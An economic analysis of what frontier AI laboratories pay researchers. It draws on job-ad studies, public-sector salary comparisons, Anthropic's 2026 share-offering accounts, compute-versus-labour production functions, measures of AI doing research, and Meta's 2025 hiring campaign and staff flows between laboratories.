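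There is plenty of data on more ordinary benefits. Castaneda, Bone and Stephany (2026), in *Pay and Beyond*, analysed about ten million American job advertisements from 2018 to 2025. They counted a job as an AI job if the advertisement mentioned at least one of 279 AI skills. This definition includes many marketing and finance jobs, so the results describe AI jobs in general, and frontier researchers are at most a tiny part of the sample.

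Employers were more likely to advertise remote work, parental leave and an inclusive culture for AI jobs than for comparable jobs, but not paid leave or help with tuition fees. AI jobs also paid more, with a premium for AI skills of close to 30% by the end of 2025, so employers were mostly adding these benefits to high pay. But after 2022, AI jobs that offered remote work tended to carry a smaller premium, which is consistent with workers giving up some pay to work from home.

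Castaneda and colleagues also cite a study in which American technology workers would have taken a 25% pay cut, on average, for remote or hybrid work, although companies often paid the same salary either way. Similarly, a researcher who loves her work might be willing to accept less, but her pay could stay the same if her employer has to match a rival's offer. Job advertisements list only the pay employers offer, so they can't show how much less workers would accept.

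### People who take the lower-paid jobs

Stronger evidence comes from people who use similar skills for much less money. Several public bodies and non-profits need staff who can test frontier models and understand how companies build them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, compared what some of them pay for technical work:

| Employer | What it does | Base pay |
|---|---|---|
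| EU AI Office | Enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models | $52,000–$109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests frontier models for the British government | $126,000–$175,000 |
| METR | Non-profit that measures what frontier models can do | $200,000–$340,000 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, European offices | Develop and sell AI models | $241,000–$422,000, with some above $724,000 |

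The best-paid technical expert at the EU AI Office earns less than half the lowest salary in the companies' range. Someone at the top of the British range could earn at least $66,000 more at a company, if one would hire her. The companies' figures leave out shares, which can be worth far more than salary.

These people are clearly willing to work for what they are paid. If some of them could do frontier research, at least some of the researchers companies need would work for a small fraction of the sums in the news. Their jobs also offer more than pay. The British institute has priority access to national supercomputers, and staff who worry about AI's dangers can work directly on those dangers.

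The comparison has several weaknesses. Gardhouse and colleagues took the companies' figures from employees' reports on Glassdoor and Levels.fyi, but took the public bodies' figures from official pay scales and job advertisements. The jobs also call for different experience. Companies pay most for people who have led a large training run, and someone can be very good at testing a finished model without having done that. A junior researcher may also treat two years at a public institute as training for a better-paid job, much as a biologist might publish papers to get one.

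The lower-paying bodies also have trouble hiring. The EU AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, against a target of 140, and that total includes lawyers, economists and administrators. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models wanted 200 people to implement the AI Act, including 100 in the AI safety unit. Gardhouse and colleagues call pay a major barrier, but they also describe slow recruitment, rigid employment rules and pressure to balance staff between member states. The vacancies therefore do not show how many people turned the jobs down over salary.

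A low salary can therefore attract some capable people but not enough, as at the language school in Paris. If 20 people would do a job for $150,000, an institute that needs 10 can fill every post, but a company that needs 60 has to pay more.

### What a refused offer shows

Turning down $50 million or $100 million is often weak evidence that someone isn't driven by money, because leaving an AI company can mean giving up a lot of it. Staff receive shares that vest, or become theirs to keep, over several years, and they usually lose the unvested ones if they leave.

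Suppose a researcher has $20 million of unvested shares in Laboratory A. She thinks they are equally likely to triple in value or fall by half, which gives them an expected value of $35 million. Laboratory B offers her $30 million in cash over the same period, with the same salary. If she stays, newspapers may report that she turned down $30 million for the mission, although she already had a large financial incentive to stay and expects to be $5 million better off.

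A researcher who leaves can take her vested shares with her, so they give her no direct reason to stay. If they have made her rich, as they did many early OpenAI employees, she may need a larger offer to change jobs, yet still be willing to do the research itself for very little.

Researchers who believe in the mission also have reason to expect more from their shares. A researcher who is convinced that her company will build AGI probably expects it to become extremely valuable. She may be sincere when she says she is staying for the good of humanity, but she would also stay for the money. A researcher who refuses one offer may also accept a later one. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, turned Meta down in 2025 but joined it within months.

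A researcher who chooses computing over salary may also be expensive to hire. Suppose she will join only if she gets 1,000 more chips for her own projects. At $2 an hour per chip, that would cost the company about $17.5 million a year. If the company would have run the same experiments without her, the chips are an ordinary research cost and belong in K, the other development costs in the firm's calculation. If it runs them only to keep her happy, they are an incentive and belong in W, the cost of getting her to work there, even though she receives none of the money.

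To separate mission from expected wealth, economists could repeat Stern's study with AI researchers who hold several offers. They would need to record the unvested shares each researcher would lose, what she expects those shares to be worth, how much computing power each employer promises and whether it would let her publish. Then they could compare offers of equal monetary value from employers with different aims.

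Events inside companies could also provide evidence. When a private company lets its staff sell shares, some employees may end up with plenty of cash and little left to vest. If they still turn down better-paid offers with similar computing, expected wealth no longer explains their choice well, although loyalty to colleagues or a dislike of moving might. It would also help to know who leaves when a company's valuation falls but its aims stay the same, and who leaves when its aims change while its shares are still rising.

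## What laboratories spend on people, computing and AI labour

Until late 2026, most of what outsiders knew about pay at frontier laboratories came from leaks and reported job offers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave them company accounts. American companies must publish this document before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on October 26 and added unaudited figures for July to September a week later. The company pays its staff a great deal but spends several times as much on computing.

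### Pay beside computing

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Employee costs were $1.7 billion in the third quarter. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, gives the average as $106,920 per employee per month, or about $1.3 million a year. This includes salaries, bonuses, benefits, payroll taxes and pay in shares or options. Shares and options accounted for $1.1 billion of the quarterly total, according to IT之家's *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (2026). That leaves about $450,000 a year per employee in other employee costs.

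Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the same three months, according to *Anthropic*, Sacra's profile of the company for investors. That is about $1.9 million per employee for the quarter, almost six times the $321,000 it spent on pay.

The ratio was lower earlier in the year. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, lists the main costs for the first half, and the table compares them with those for the third quarter. The percentages are calculated from the reported totals.

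| | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All operating costs | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $8.9 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Personnel | $3.2 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Personnel as a share of operating costs | 19% | 10% |
| Personnel as a share of computing | 35% | 17% |

Anthropic spent slightly more on computing in the third quarter than in the previous six months, partly because it rented chips at short notice. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that $5.0 billion of the third-quarter bill was for computing under short-term commitments, which costs far more than the same capacity under a multi-year contract. If that computing had cost half as much, spending on personnel would have been 23% of spending on computing instead of 17%.

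Anthropic also recorded a $2.0 billion charge for a programme that matches employees' gifts to charity, which was more than its whole personnel bill. The accounts list this charge separately, but an employee who cares about a cause may value the match almost as much as pay. Counting it as pay would raise the third-quarter personnel figure to $3.7 billion, or 38% of computing spending.

These ratios describe the whole company. The 5,300 employees include salespeople and lawyers, and the computing bill includes the cost of running Claude for customers. Comparing research pay with research computing would be a better way to judge what a researcher's ideas are worth to a laboratory. Epoch AI, which tracks industry trends, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and development. If Anthropic spent the same proportion on research in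 the third quarter, its research computing cost about $7 billion, and the pay of all its staff came to 24% of that. But Anthropic's customers now use its models far more heavily, so research may account for a smaller share of its computing. If that share was only a quarter, the pay of all staff would be 69% of research computing. Researchers receive only part of that pay, so the percentage for them alone is lower in both cases.

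Pay also matters more to a company's profits than its share of costs suggests. Halving everyone's pay would have saved Anthropic $850 million in the third quarter, enough to turn its operating loss of $567 million into a profit of $283 million. Cutting its computing bill by a tenth would have saved slightly more.

The gap between spending on computing and spending on staff is likely to widen. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and about $447.5 billion before 2031. At the third-quarter rate, staff would cost $6.8 billion over those twelve months, about a tenth as much. One equipment lease commits Anthropic to roughly $25 billion a year in rent for five years.

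If general AI earns less than investors hope, computing contracts will be much harder to cut back than pay. Anthropic may have to pay for computing capacity even if it doesn't use it. A company in trouble can stop hiring, though, and the shares it has already promised to staff lose value along with the company.

### How a rising share price inflates pay

Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $183 billion that September, $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May. Its public offering in November valued it at $1.5 trillion. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, puts the employees' combined holdings at $232 billion, or roughly $44 million per employee. That is more than thirty times the average yearly cost of an employee in the company's accounts.

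The two figures differ mainly because they value shares on different dates. Under American accounting rules, a company generally values a share grant on the day it makes the grant, then spreads that cost over the years in which the shares vest. Suppose a researcher joined Anthropic in March 2025 and received $1 million in shares, vesting over four years. The accounts would show a cost of $250,000 a year. By November 2026, Anthropic's valuation had risen about 24-fold. After allowing for the new shares it sold to investors in that period, her grant would be worth roughly $18 million. A newspaper might then describe her as earning $4.5 million a year, although the grant was worth $250,000 a year when she accepted the job.

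The extra $17 million is more like the return on a successful investment, and her equity could have lost value instead. Anthropic did not have to offer her that $17 million to recruit her. Other shareholders still bear the cost, since she now owns a valuable part of the company that would otherwise belong to them.

A higher share price doesn't necessarily raise the cost of the next recruit. If Anthropic offers a similar researcher the same number of shares, the grant now costs it $18 million, but it could instead offer her about one-eighteenth as many, worth $1 million, and report the same cost as before. Reported pay rises with the share price only if the company doesn't reduce the number of shares it grants in proportion, and it may be reluctant to reduce them when rivals are bidding for the same people.

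After 20 months, the first researcher still has 28 months of shares left to vest, worth more than $10 million. She would lose them if she left, so a rival would have to make up most of that loss to hire her.

The $44 million average depends heavily on the share price. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share, but the company sold its shares for $83. At $70, the average employee would have held about $7 million less.

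The distribution behind the average is also very unequal. Anthropic's seven founders own about $19.9 billion each. If the $232 billion includes their stakes, everyone else averages about $17.5 million. At least 400 early employees hold $100 million or more, so a typical recent recruit has far less than the $17.5 million average.

Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, and can sell another 35% after the company reports its results for 2026. Many will soon be able to stop working, which will make it clearer how many would do the research without large further rewards.

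### Other laboratories and earlier years

OpenAI's reported pay is higher still. *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History* (Wall Street Journal, 2025) put its average stock-based compensation at about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of roughly 4,000. That was about 34 times the average at 18 other large technology companies in the year before they went public. Anthropic's third-quarter figure works out at about $830,000 a year per employee in shares. Its accounts leave out the rise in value after each grant, so its employees may not have done worse than OpenAI's.

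At those numbers, OpenAI's shares for staff cost about $6 billion for the year. Computing was again the larger expense. capefearadvisors calculates in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in total costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing and one of its investors. That is about $17 billion, though it may not cover the same year as the $6 billion for shares.

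Average pay in the industry was already high in 2016. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had staff costs of $138 million in 2016 for about 400 employees, or $345,000 each, Cade Metz reported in *A.I. Researchers Are Making More Than $1 Million, Even at a Nonprofit* (The New York Times, 2018). In the same year, OpenAI, then a non-profit, paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million. He told Metz that he had turned down offers worth several times as much.

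Anthropic's average of $1.3 million is a little under four times DeepMind's in 2016, before allowing for inflation. The comparison is rough because DeepMind's costs may cover a different mix of jobs and types of pay. The highest pay has risen much faster. Sutskever's $1.9 million was exceptional in 2016, and the largest packages reported since, such as those from Meta, are at least 50 times as big.

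The best-paid researchers in China earn less than researchers with the largest American packages, but far more than the average employee of either American company. 华尔街见闻 reported yearly pay of more than 100 million yuan (about $15 million at the November 2026 exchange rate) for the most sought-after people, and 5,000 yuan ($750) a day for some interns. The best new computer science doctorates were getting 7 million yuan (just over $1 million) in the spring. These figures are for a few people whom several companies want, so they are weak evidence about average pay.

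Pay has risen, but it has become easier for a successful laboratory to afford. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's personnel costs were more than twice its revenue in 2023 but 15% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A newer company without such revenue has to persuade investors to fund the same salaries.

### How computing and AI labour affect a researcher's value

What laboratories will have to pay in future depends partly on how well researchers, chips and AI systems can stand in for one another. Economists study this with a production function, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs produces. A simple one for research is

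R = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here R is the amount of research a laboratory produces, C is its research computing and L is its research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it. The number ρ sets how easily computing and labour can replace each other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing, a laboratory that wants to keep its costs down will raise its ratio of computing to researchers by σ%, where σ is the elasticity. If σ is 0, it won't change the ratio, much as a haulage firm needs one driver per lorry whatever drivers cost. If σ is very high, it will switch almost entirely to whichever input is cheaper. Economists call the two inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

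Suppose C and L both start at 1 and an extra researcher is worth $1 million a year. The table shows what she is worth after each of three changes, if the value of each unit of research stays the same. In the third column, AI systems can do everything a researcher does, and the laboratory adds enough of them to quadruple its research labour.

| Elasticity of substitution | Four times the computing | Four times the labour, through AI | Four times both |
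|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | $2.56 million | $160,000 | $1 million |
| 1 | $2 million | $500,000 | $1 million |
| 2 (substitutes) | $1.5 million | $750,000 | $1 million |

More computing makes a researcher more valuable in every row, but most of all when computing and researchers are complements, because chips then sit idle without someone to design good experiments. When they are complements, the arrival of AI labour also lowers her value, because a much larger workforce has to share the same chips and one more worker adds little. If computing grows as fast as labour, she is worth the same as at the start.

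AI labour also needs computing. A chip that is running an AI researcher can't run an experiment at the same time, so a laboratory that multiplies its AI workforce may make computing scarcer. More of the value of research would then go to whoever owns the chips.

The table assumes that AI can do all of a researcher's work. If it can do only some of it, the people who do the rest may become more valuable. Suppose each project consists of ten tasks, and each task takes one researcher a month. A team of 100 people finishes ten projects a month. If a project is worth $1 million after computing costs, a month of a researcher's time is worth $100,000. Now suppose AI takes over nine of the tasks at negligible cost, and people still do the tenth, deciding what to test. Each project then takes one researcher a month, so with enough computing the team can finish 100 projects a month, and each researcher's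 month is worth $1 million.

If the laboratory has only enough computing for 20 projects a month, it needs just 20 of its 100 researchers. They compete for those 20 jobs, so their pay could fall towards what they could earn elsewhere, even though output has doubled.

Pay also depends on who is good at the remaining task. Researchers with a gift for choosing experiments could earn more than before, while those whose strength was writing fast, reliable code could earn less, because laboratories no longer need to pay a premium for it. Pay within a laboratory could therefore become more unequal while the average hardly changed.

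### Estimates of the elasticity

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between research computing and human research labour. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how each company's ratio of computing to researchers changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. One version of their model gave an elasticity of about 2.6, which makes computing and researchers substitutes. The other version, using the same data, gave an elasticity of about zero, which means that more of one is of almost no use without more of the other.

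The two versions measure computing differently. The first uses the total amount a company has for research. As chips became cheaper, this grew much faster than the number of researchers, which looks like companies substituting computing for researchers. The second counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of the best current models. Those models also grew, so each experiment needed more computing. By this measure, computing grew much less, and the apparent substitution disappeared.

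Which version is right depends on how well small experiments predict results at full size. If a method that works on a small model usually works on a large one, researchers with limited computing can make progress by running many small tests, and the first version is closer to the truth. If some methods fail only at full size, as the Chinese researchers who described their "recipes" suggest, the second is closer. The true figure may lie in between and differ from one kind of research to another. Both estimates are imprecise because they rely on rough cost data from only four companies.

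Estimates from other industries suggest that capital and labour are complements. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, put the elasticity of substitution between them in American manufacturing at between 0.5 and 0.7. But computer chips are a very different kind of capital from machine tools, and they can now perform some of the workers' mental tasks. Whitfill and Wu's data also end before AI systems did much research, so they cannot show how well AI labour replaces people.

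A few months of Anthropic's accounts can't settle whether computing substitutes for researchers or complements them. The company's computing bill per quarter more than doubled between the first half of 2026 and the third quarter, while its personnel bill rose by about 8%. Researchers' share of spending fell, which seems to favour substitution, because one might expect that share to rise as computing became more plentiful if the two were strong complements. But much of the extra computing went to customers or cost more than usual, and share grants spread the cost of pay over several years.

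### How much research AI already does

Anthropic has a strong incentive to replace human research labour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve its own successors. On this reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

Rolfes's June analyst's note, *Anthropic* (2026), reported that Claude was responsible for more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products, and that the company's engineers produced eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which drew on the October filing, reported that Claude was writing over 90% of the company's code contributions by September. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The two multiples have different baselines,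 so comparing them doesn't show how much output grew over the summer.

Both measure the volume of code. An engineer who once wrote 50 lines by hand may now ask for 2,000 and spend the day checking them. That could be a large gain, but it isn't 40 times as much progress, particularly if the experiment that uses the code still takes a week to run. In the ten-task example, this is like making one or two tasks much faster and leaving the others as they were.

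A second measure tracks research more directly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, with people still supervising. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, so a shared error in how those models judge research would affect the result. The rise is easier to trust than the exact level if the models applied the same standard throughout.

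If Claude's 26% freed researchers from 26% of their work, and they used that time equally well on the rest, each would get about 35% more done (1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35). This is probably too high for August, since supervising Claude takes time. At 90%, by the same calculation, each would get ten times as much done, so the effect on researchers' value could be modest for some time and then grow very quickly.

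METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and concluded that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

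This is the strongest of the measures because an outside body made it and it tracks how good the models are. It has two main weaknesses. First, it covers well-specified tasks, and models may be improving more slowly at work that includes deciding what the goal should be. Second, the cause of the progress is harder to establish than its speed. Anthropic spent more than four times as much on computing in the first nine months of 2026 as in the same period of 2025, and hired many more people. Either change would speed up research without any help from AI. METR allowed for other causes when it said "most", but Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from the published version, so outsiders can't check how much of the progress came from AI.

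On November 2, Anthropic warned investors that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", Rijo reports. In a further amendment on November 10, it said it had met that threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

AI labour is also very cheap by the hour. Sacra describes a project in which about 950 Claude agents searched biological data for 21 hours and processed 210 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Even at $50 per million tokens, the highest price Sacra lists, the project would have cost $10,500, or about 53 cents per agent-hour. Assuming 160 hours of work a month, the average Anthropic employee costs about $670 an hour. An agent could therefore be a thousandth as useful per hour as an employee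 and still be worth using. But nobody has established how many agent-hours replace an hour of a good researcher's time, and for some decisions no number may be enough.

### Signs in hiring and pay

Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold in the 21 months to September 2026, during which Claude came to write most of the company's code. One would expect Anthropic to hire fewer people if AI labour were already replacing researchers on a large scale. However, many of the recruits may work in sales or support, so research hiring could still have slowed.

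Anthropic employs few people for its market value. IT之家 compares its 5,300 employees with the roughly 67,000 at Meta, which has a similar market value, and quotes a statement in Anthropic's filing that the density of talent matters more than the amount. A company might hire this way because it expects AI to do most routine work, or because it has fewer products to look after than Meta.

There are some signs that the gap between top and mid-level pay is widening. Huxiu announced in the headline of its article about Yao Xingcheng's move to Thinking Machines Lab that the middle tier of AI talent had begun to lose value. Top pay packages in China were still rising at the time. We would expect this widening gap from the ten-task example if AI takes over the work of competent engineers before it can replace the people who direct them. But a growing supply of engineers who can work with large models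 would have the same effect. Neither explanation fits well with the fast rise in pay for new PhD graduates that spring.

High pay in 2026 may also partly reflect some researchers' expectation that AI will erode the value of their skills within a few years. Someone who had expected to earn $1 million a year for ten years, but now expects to earn for only three, would need about $3.3 million a year to earn the same total.

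## Whether high pay adds researchers or moves the same ones around

A researcher may be worth $10 million a year to a company and still be willing to do the work for $400,000. People who say frontier research needs enormous pay usually have the larger figure in mind, while those who stress interesting problems and a sense of mission are thinking of the smaller one. Her pay falls between the two, depending largely on how many companies want to hire her.

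### From one bidder to two

Suppose Laboratory A is the only employer doing frontier research. Any salary between $400,000 and $10 million leaves both the laboratory and the researcher better off than if she went elsewhere, so they bargain over the $9.6 million in between. If she bargains well enough to get a tenth of it, she earns $1.36 million.

Laboratory B then opens, and her work would be worth $8 million a year there. B will bid up to $8 million, so she and A now bargain over only the last $2 million. If she gets a tenth of that, she earns $8.2 million. Her pay has risen sixfold, although she does the same job for the same employer and would still do it for $400,000.

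In general her pay is m + β(V − m), where V is her value to the highest bidder, m is what her best alternative would pay, and β is the share of the difference she wins by bargaining. B's arrival raised m from $400,000 to $8 million. After that, her bargaining skill hardly matters, because she would earn $8 million even if β were zero.

B's bid added no research in this example, but high pay can in other cases. Suppose an equally able mathematician earns $3 million at a trading firm and would not move for less. She would turn down $1.36 million, but Laboratory A would be willing to pay more, and by the same formula she and the laboratory would settle on $3.7 million. Recruiting her takes millions of dollars, but not a second bidder or $8 million.

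A move between rivals can also add value. If the first researcher had started at B and A had hired her away, her work would have been worth $10 million instead of $8 million, a gain of $2 million minus whatever B lost while replacing her. But high pay can also reduce the amount of research, because someone who has made $50 million can afford to stop working.

### Meta's hiring campaign

In the summer of 2025, Meta joined the bidding for many of the best-known AI researchers at once. In a July memo, Zuckerberg announced a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and named 11 key recruits, according to the Chinese technology site 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026). Meta also paid about $14.9 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer.

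The size of the offers is disputed. Altman said publicly that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, with even more in yearly pay. 虎嗅网 reports that Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that anyone had received such a bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. According to 智东西, Stone said that a few leadership posts came with total packages of $100 million. A signing bonus is paid up front, whereas a $100 million package spread over four years is $25 million a year, and the recipient gets all of it only by staying.

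Meta made its largest reported offer to Andrew Tulloch, who had worked there for 11 years before leaving for OpenAI in 2023 and then co-founding Thinking Machines Lab. The Wall Street Journal reported that the offer could have been worth up to $1.5 billion, but only with the highest bonuses and an exceptional rise in Meta's share price (relayed in 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta*, 2026). Tulloch turned it down, then rejoined Meta a few months later on undisclosed terms.

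Ruoming Pang, who oversaw AI models at Apple, accepted a package from Meta worth hundreds of millions of dollars over several years. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that this was more than Apple's top leaders earned, apart from its chief executive, and that Apple made no counter-offer. If Apple had been the only other bidder, Meta could have hired Pang for slightly more than the most Apple would pay. Either Meta expected other companies to bid or it did not know how much Apple would pay.

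Some researchers refused Meta's offers, including the Anthropic staff whom Ben Mann described. While Meta was hiring, Elon Musk's company xAI recruited more than a dozen of Meta's researchers and engineers. Musk called Meta's offers "insane" and told recruits that xAI's shares had more room to grow.

Jiahui Yu, one of the 11 people in Zuckerberg's memo, announced on August 14, 2026 that he was leaving after 14 months to start a company. He said he wanted to work on something vital to humanity's future that few people were exploring. 智东西 thinks he probably had one of the $100 million packages. If he did, and it vested evenly over four years, he earned about $29 million and gave up about $71 million. But founders can make even more. David Silver left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, which investors valued at $5.1 billion after its first funding round. Yu may therefore have left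 out of a sense of mission, out of ambition or in the hope of earning more.

Tulloch resigned in September. Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch had delayed his departure until Meta launched its Muse models and assistant, and that his reasons were unclear. He went to Anthropic to work on training and inference, according to *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (2026), from the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Mann had said that a 1% gain in inference would be worth an incredible amount to the company.

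Several other well-known researchers have moved among the same few employers. The table shows the moves of five of them, based on reports from 凤凰网科技, 虎嗅网 and Axios, including *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (Axios, 2026), and on *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026).

| Researcher | Employers, in order |
|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | Meta, OpenAI, Thinking Machines, Meta, Anthropic |
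| Luke Metz | OpenAI, Thinking Machines, OpenAI, Meta |
| Barret Zoph | OpenAI, Thinking Machines, OpenAI, Google |
| Lilian Weng | OpenAI, Thinking Machines, OpenAI |
| Noam Shazeer | Google, Character.AI, Google, OpenAI |

None of these 15 moves brought a new person into AI research. But news outlets follow these careers because the people are famous, so the table is a poor guide to how most researchers move.

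### What the campaign bought

In April 2026, nine months after the memo, Meta began releasing the work of Yu's team: Muse Spark, which reasons about images as well as text, and the generators Muse Image and Muse Video. In September it added an assistant that can send emails and shop online for its user. 凤凰网科技 calls Meta's recent models competitive and its coding agent extremely cheap. "Competitive" is a weaker claim than "leading", and the article gives no test scores, but Meta had been trying to catch up, and its recruits evidently helped build products it could sell.

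The pay for those 11 people was probably a small part of the cost. Even at $100 million each, the total would be $1.1 billion, less than a thirteenth of what Meta paid for its share of Scale AI. That share may have value apart from Wang.

Nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the hiring. Meta already had thousands of researchers and a great deal of computing power, and it would have released some model in 2026 anyway. Isolating the effect would require comparing Meta with a company that had the same staff and chips in June 2025 but spent the money on more computing or on promoting its own people. No rival is similar enough for that comparison. Measuring the effect on frontier research as a whole would also require subtracting what Apple, OpenAI and Google lost when their people left.

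The departures are hard to interpret too, because 2026 was a turbulent year at Meta. Klaric (2026), in *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI*, summarises a Reuters investigation, according to which Zuckerberg backed and then dropped a plan to cut team sizes by 60%, leaving low morale and a mercenary culture. Stan (2026), in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit*, reported that engineers in the 6,500-person unit were in open revolt in June after Meta drafted some of them to label data. Orosz (2026), in *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?*, dates the collapse of a well-regarded engineering culture to around April. Yu and Tulloch both worked in TBD Lab, the centre of Zuckerberg's AI plans, so they may have escaped the worst of it. Still, their leaving does not prove that money fails to keep people.

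### Who is gaining staff

Two data companies have counted researchers joining and leaving the laboratories. One, People in AI, searched LinkedIn profiles for research job titles in August 2026, and 虎嗅网 reports its figures. The other, Zeki Data, used public information from the same month to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, leaving out managers, interns and non-technical staff. Nolan (2026) published its results in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

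| Company | People in AI, 12 months to August 2026 | Zeki Data: arrivals per departure | Zeki Data: yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 778 research scientists joined, 785 left | 3 in 2025 | not reported |
| Anthropic | Research staff grew by about 150% | 22 in 2025 | 152% |
| OpenAI | not reported | 5.7 in 2025 | 97% |
| Google DeepMind | not reported | 12 in spring 2023, about 2 in summer 2026 | 27% |

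Both sources show Anthropic growing very fast and Meta doing worse, but their figures for Meta seem to conflict. Zeki counts three arrivals for every departure, while People in AI counts slightly fewer arrivals than departures. The different dates may explain much of this. Zeki's figure covers 2025, including the summer of the big offers. People in AI's figure covers twelve months starting around August 2025, so it misses many of that summer's recruits but includes the departures of any who left within a year. Meta may well have gained researchers in 2025 and stalled in 2026. The job categories also differ, since Zeki counts research engineers and applied scientists as well as research scientists.

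Another reason the net loss of seven is a weak argument against Meta's campaign is that neither company measured ability. A laboratory that replaces 785 researchers with 778 better ones has improved. The 11 famous recruits barely affect such totals. People in AI puts yearly turnover among all Meta's research scientists at about 19%. Yu and Pang had both left by August 2026, but two departures are too few to show whether recruits with exceptional packages stay longer than their colleagues.

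Anthropic's figures also need care. According to People in AI, nearly three-quarters of its researchers had joined within the past year. Suppose it began with 100 researchers and grew by 150%, to 250. If about 185 of those were new, only 65 of the original 100 remained. That implies about five arrivals for every departure, far fewer than Zeki's 22. Some of the missing 35 may have changed job titles and dropped out of the search without leaving the company. LinkedIn members write their own profiles. Coverage also varies between countries, according to *LinkedIn data*, a methodological note on the OECD's AI website. 虎嗅网 therefore treats comparisons between companies as a guide to direction only.

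Meta also had trouble keeping people before the campaign. SignalFire (2025), an investment firm that tracks careers, gave Anthropic a retention rate of 80% in May 2025. Fortune (2025) lists 78% for DeepMind, 67% for OpenAI and 64% for Meta. Anthropic had the highest rate of the four before Meta's offers made headlines, and one of its founders later publicly refused to match them. Its staff had other financial reasons to stay, since their shares were rising fast in value.

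Zeki found that three in five of those who left DeepMind in the past year went to one of three rivals (25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI). Current and former employees told Nolan that they or their colleagues left for cash, for shares in companies about to go public, and because DeepMind had turned from open-ended science towards improving its commercial model, Gemini.

If the laboratories only exchanged staff, they could not all grow, because every arrival at one would be a departure from another. Suppose a group of laboratories hires 30 people for every 10 who leave, and six of those 10 join another laboratory in the group. The other 24 hires, or 80%, come from outside the group. The best-known researchers may move between frontier laboratories while most recruits are new to them.

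Those recruits may not be new to AI, or even be researchers. Axios reports that more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, and Epoch AI found that sales was the largest category of hiring at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Zeki's figures exclude sales staff, but an engineer who joins from Apple may have been doing similar work there with fewer chips.

### Whether pay enlarges the supply

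Universities have been the largest identifiable source of industry researchers. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, write that the centre of AI research has moved decisively into private laboratories. Census-linked data in *Attention and Money Is All You Need* show that the share of AI researchers in the United States working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The share of academic AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% in the 2010s and early 2020s, and about 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later.

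Researchers who left for industry earned 63% more than similar researchers who moved between universities, compared with a 23% difference for scientists in general. After 2017, young researchers became much more likely to join firms that were over 20 years old and had more than 1,000 employees, while moves to other firms stayed level. That year, Google published its paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which works better with more data and computing. Large firms could offer both higher pay and the computing, so we can't tell from the timing which attracted people.

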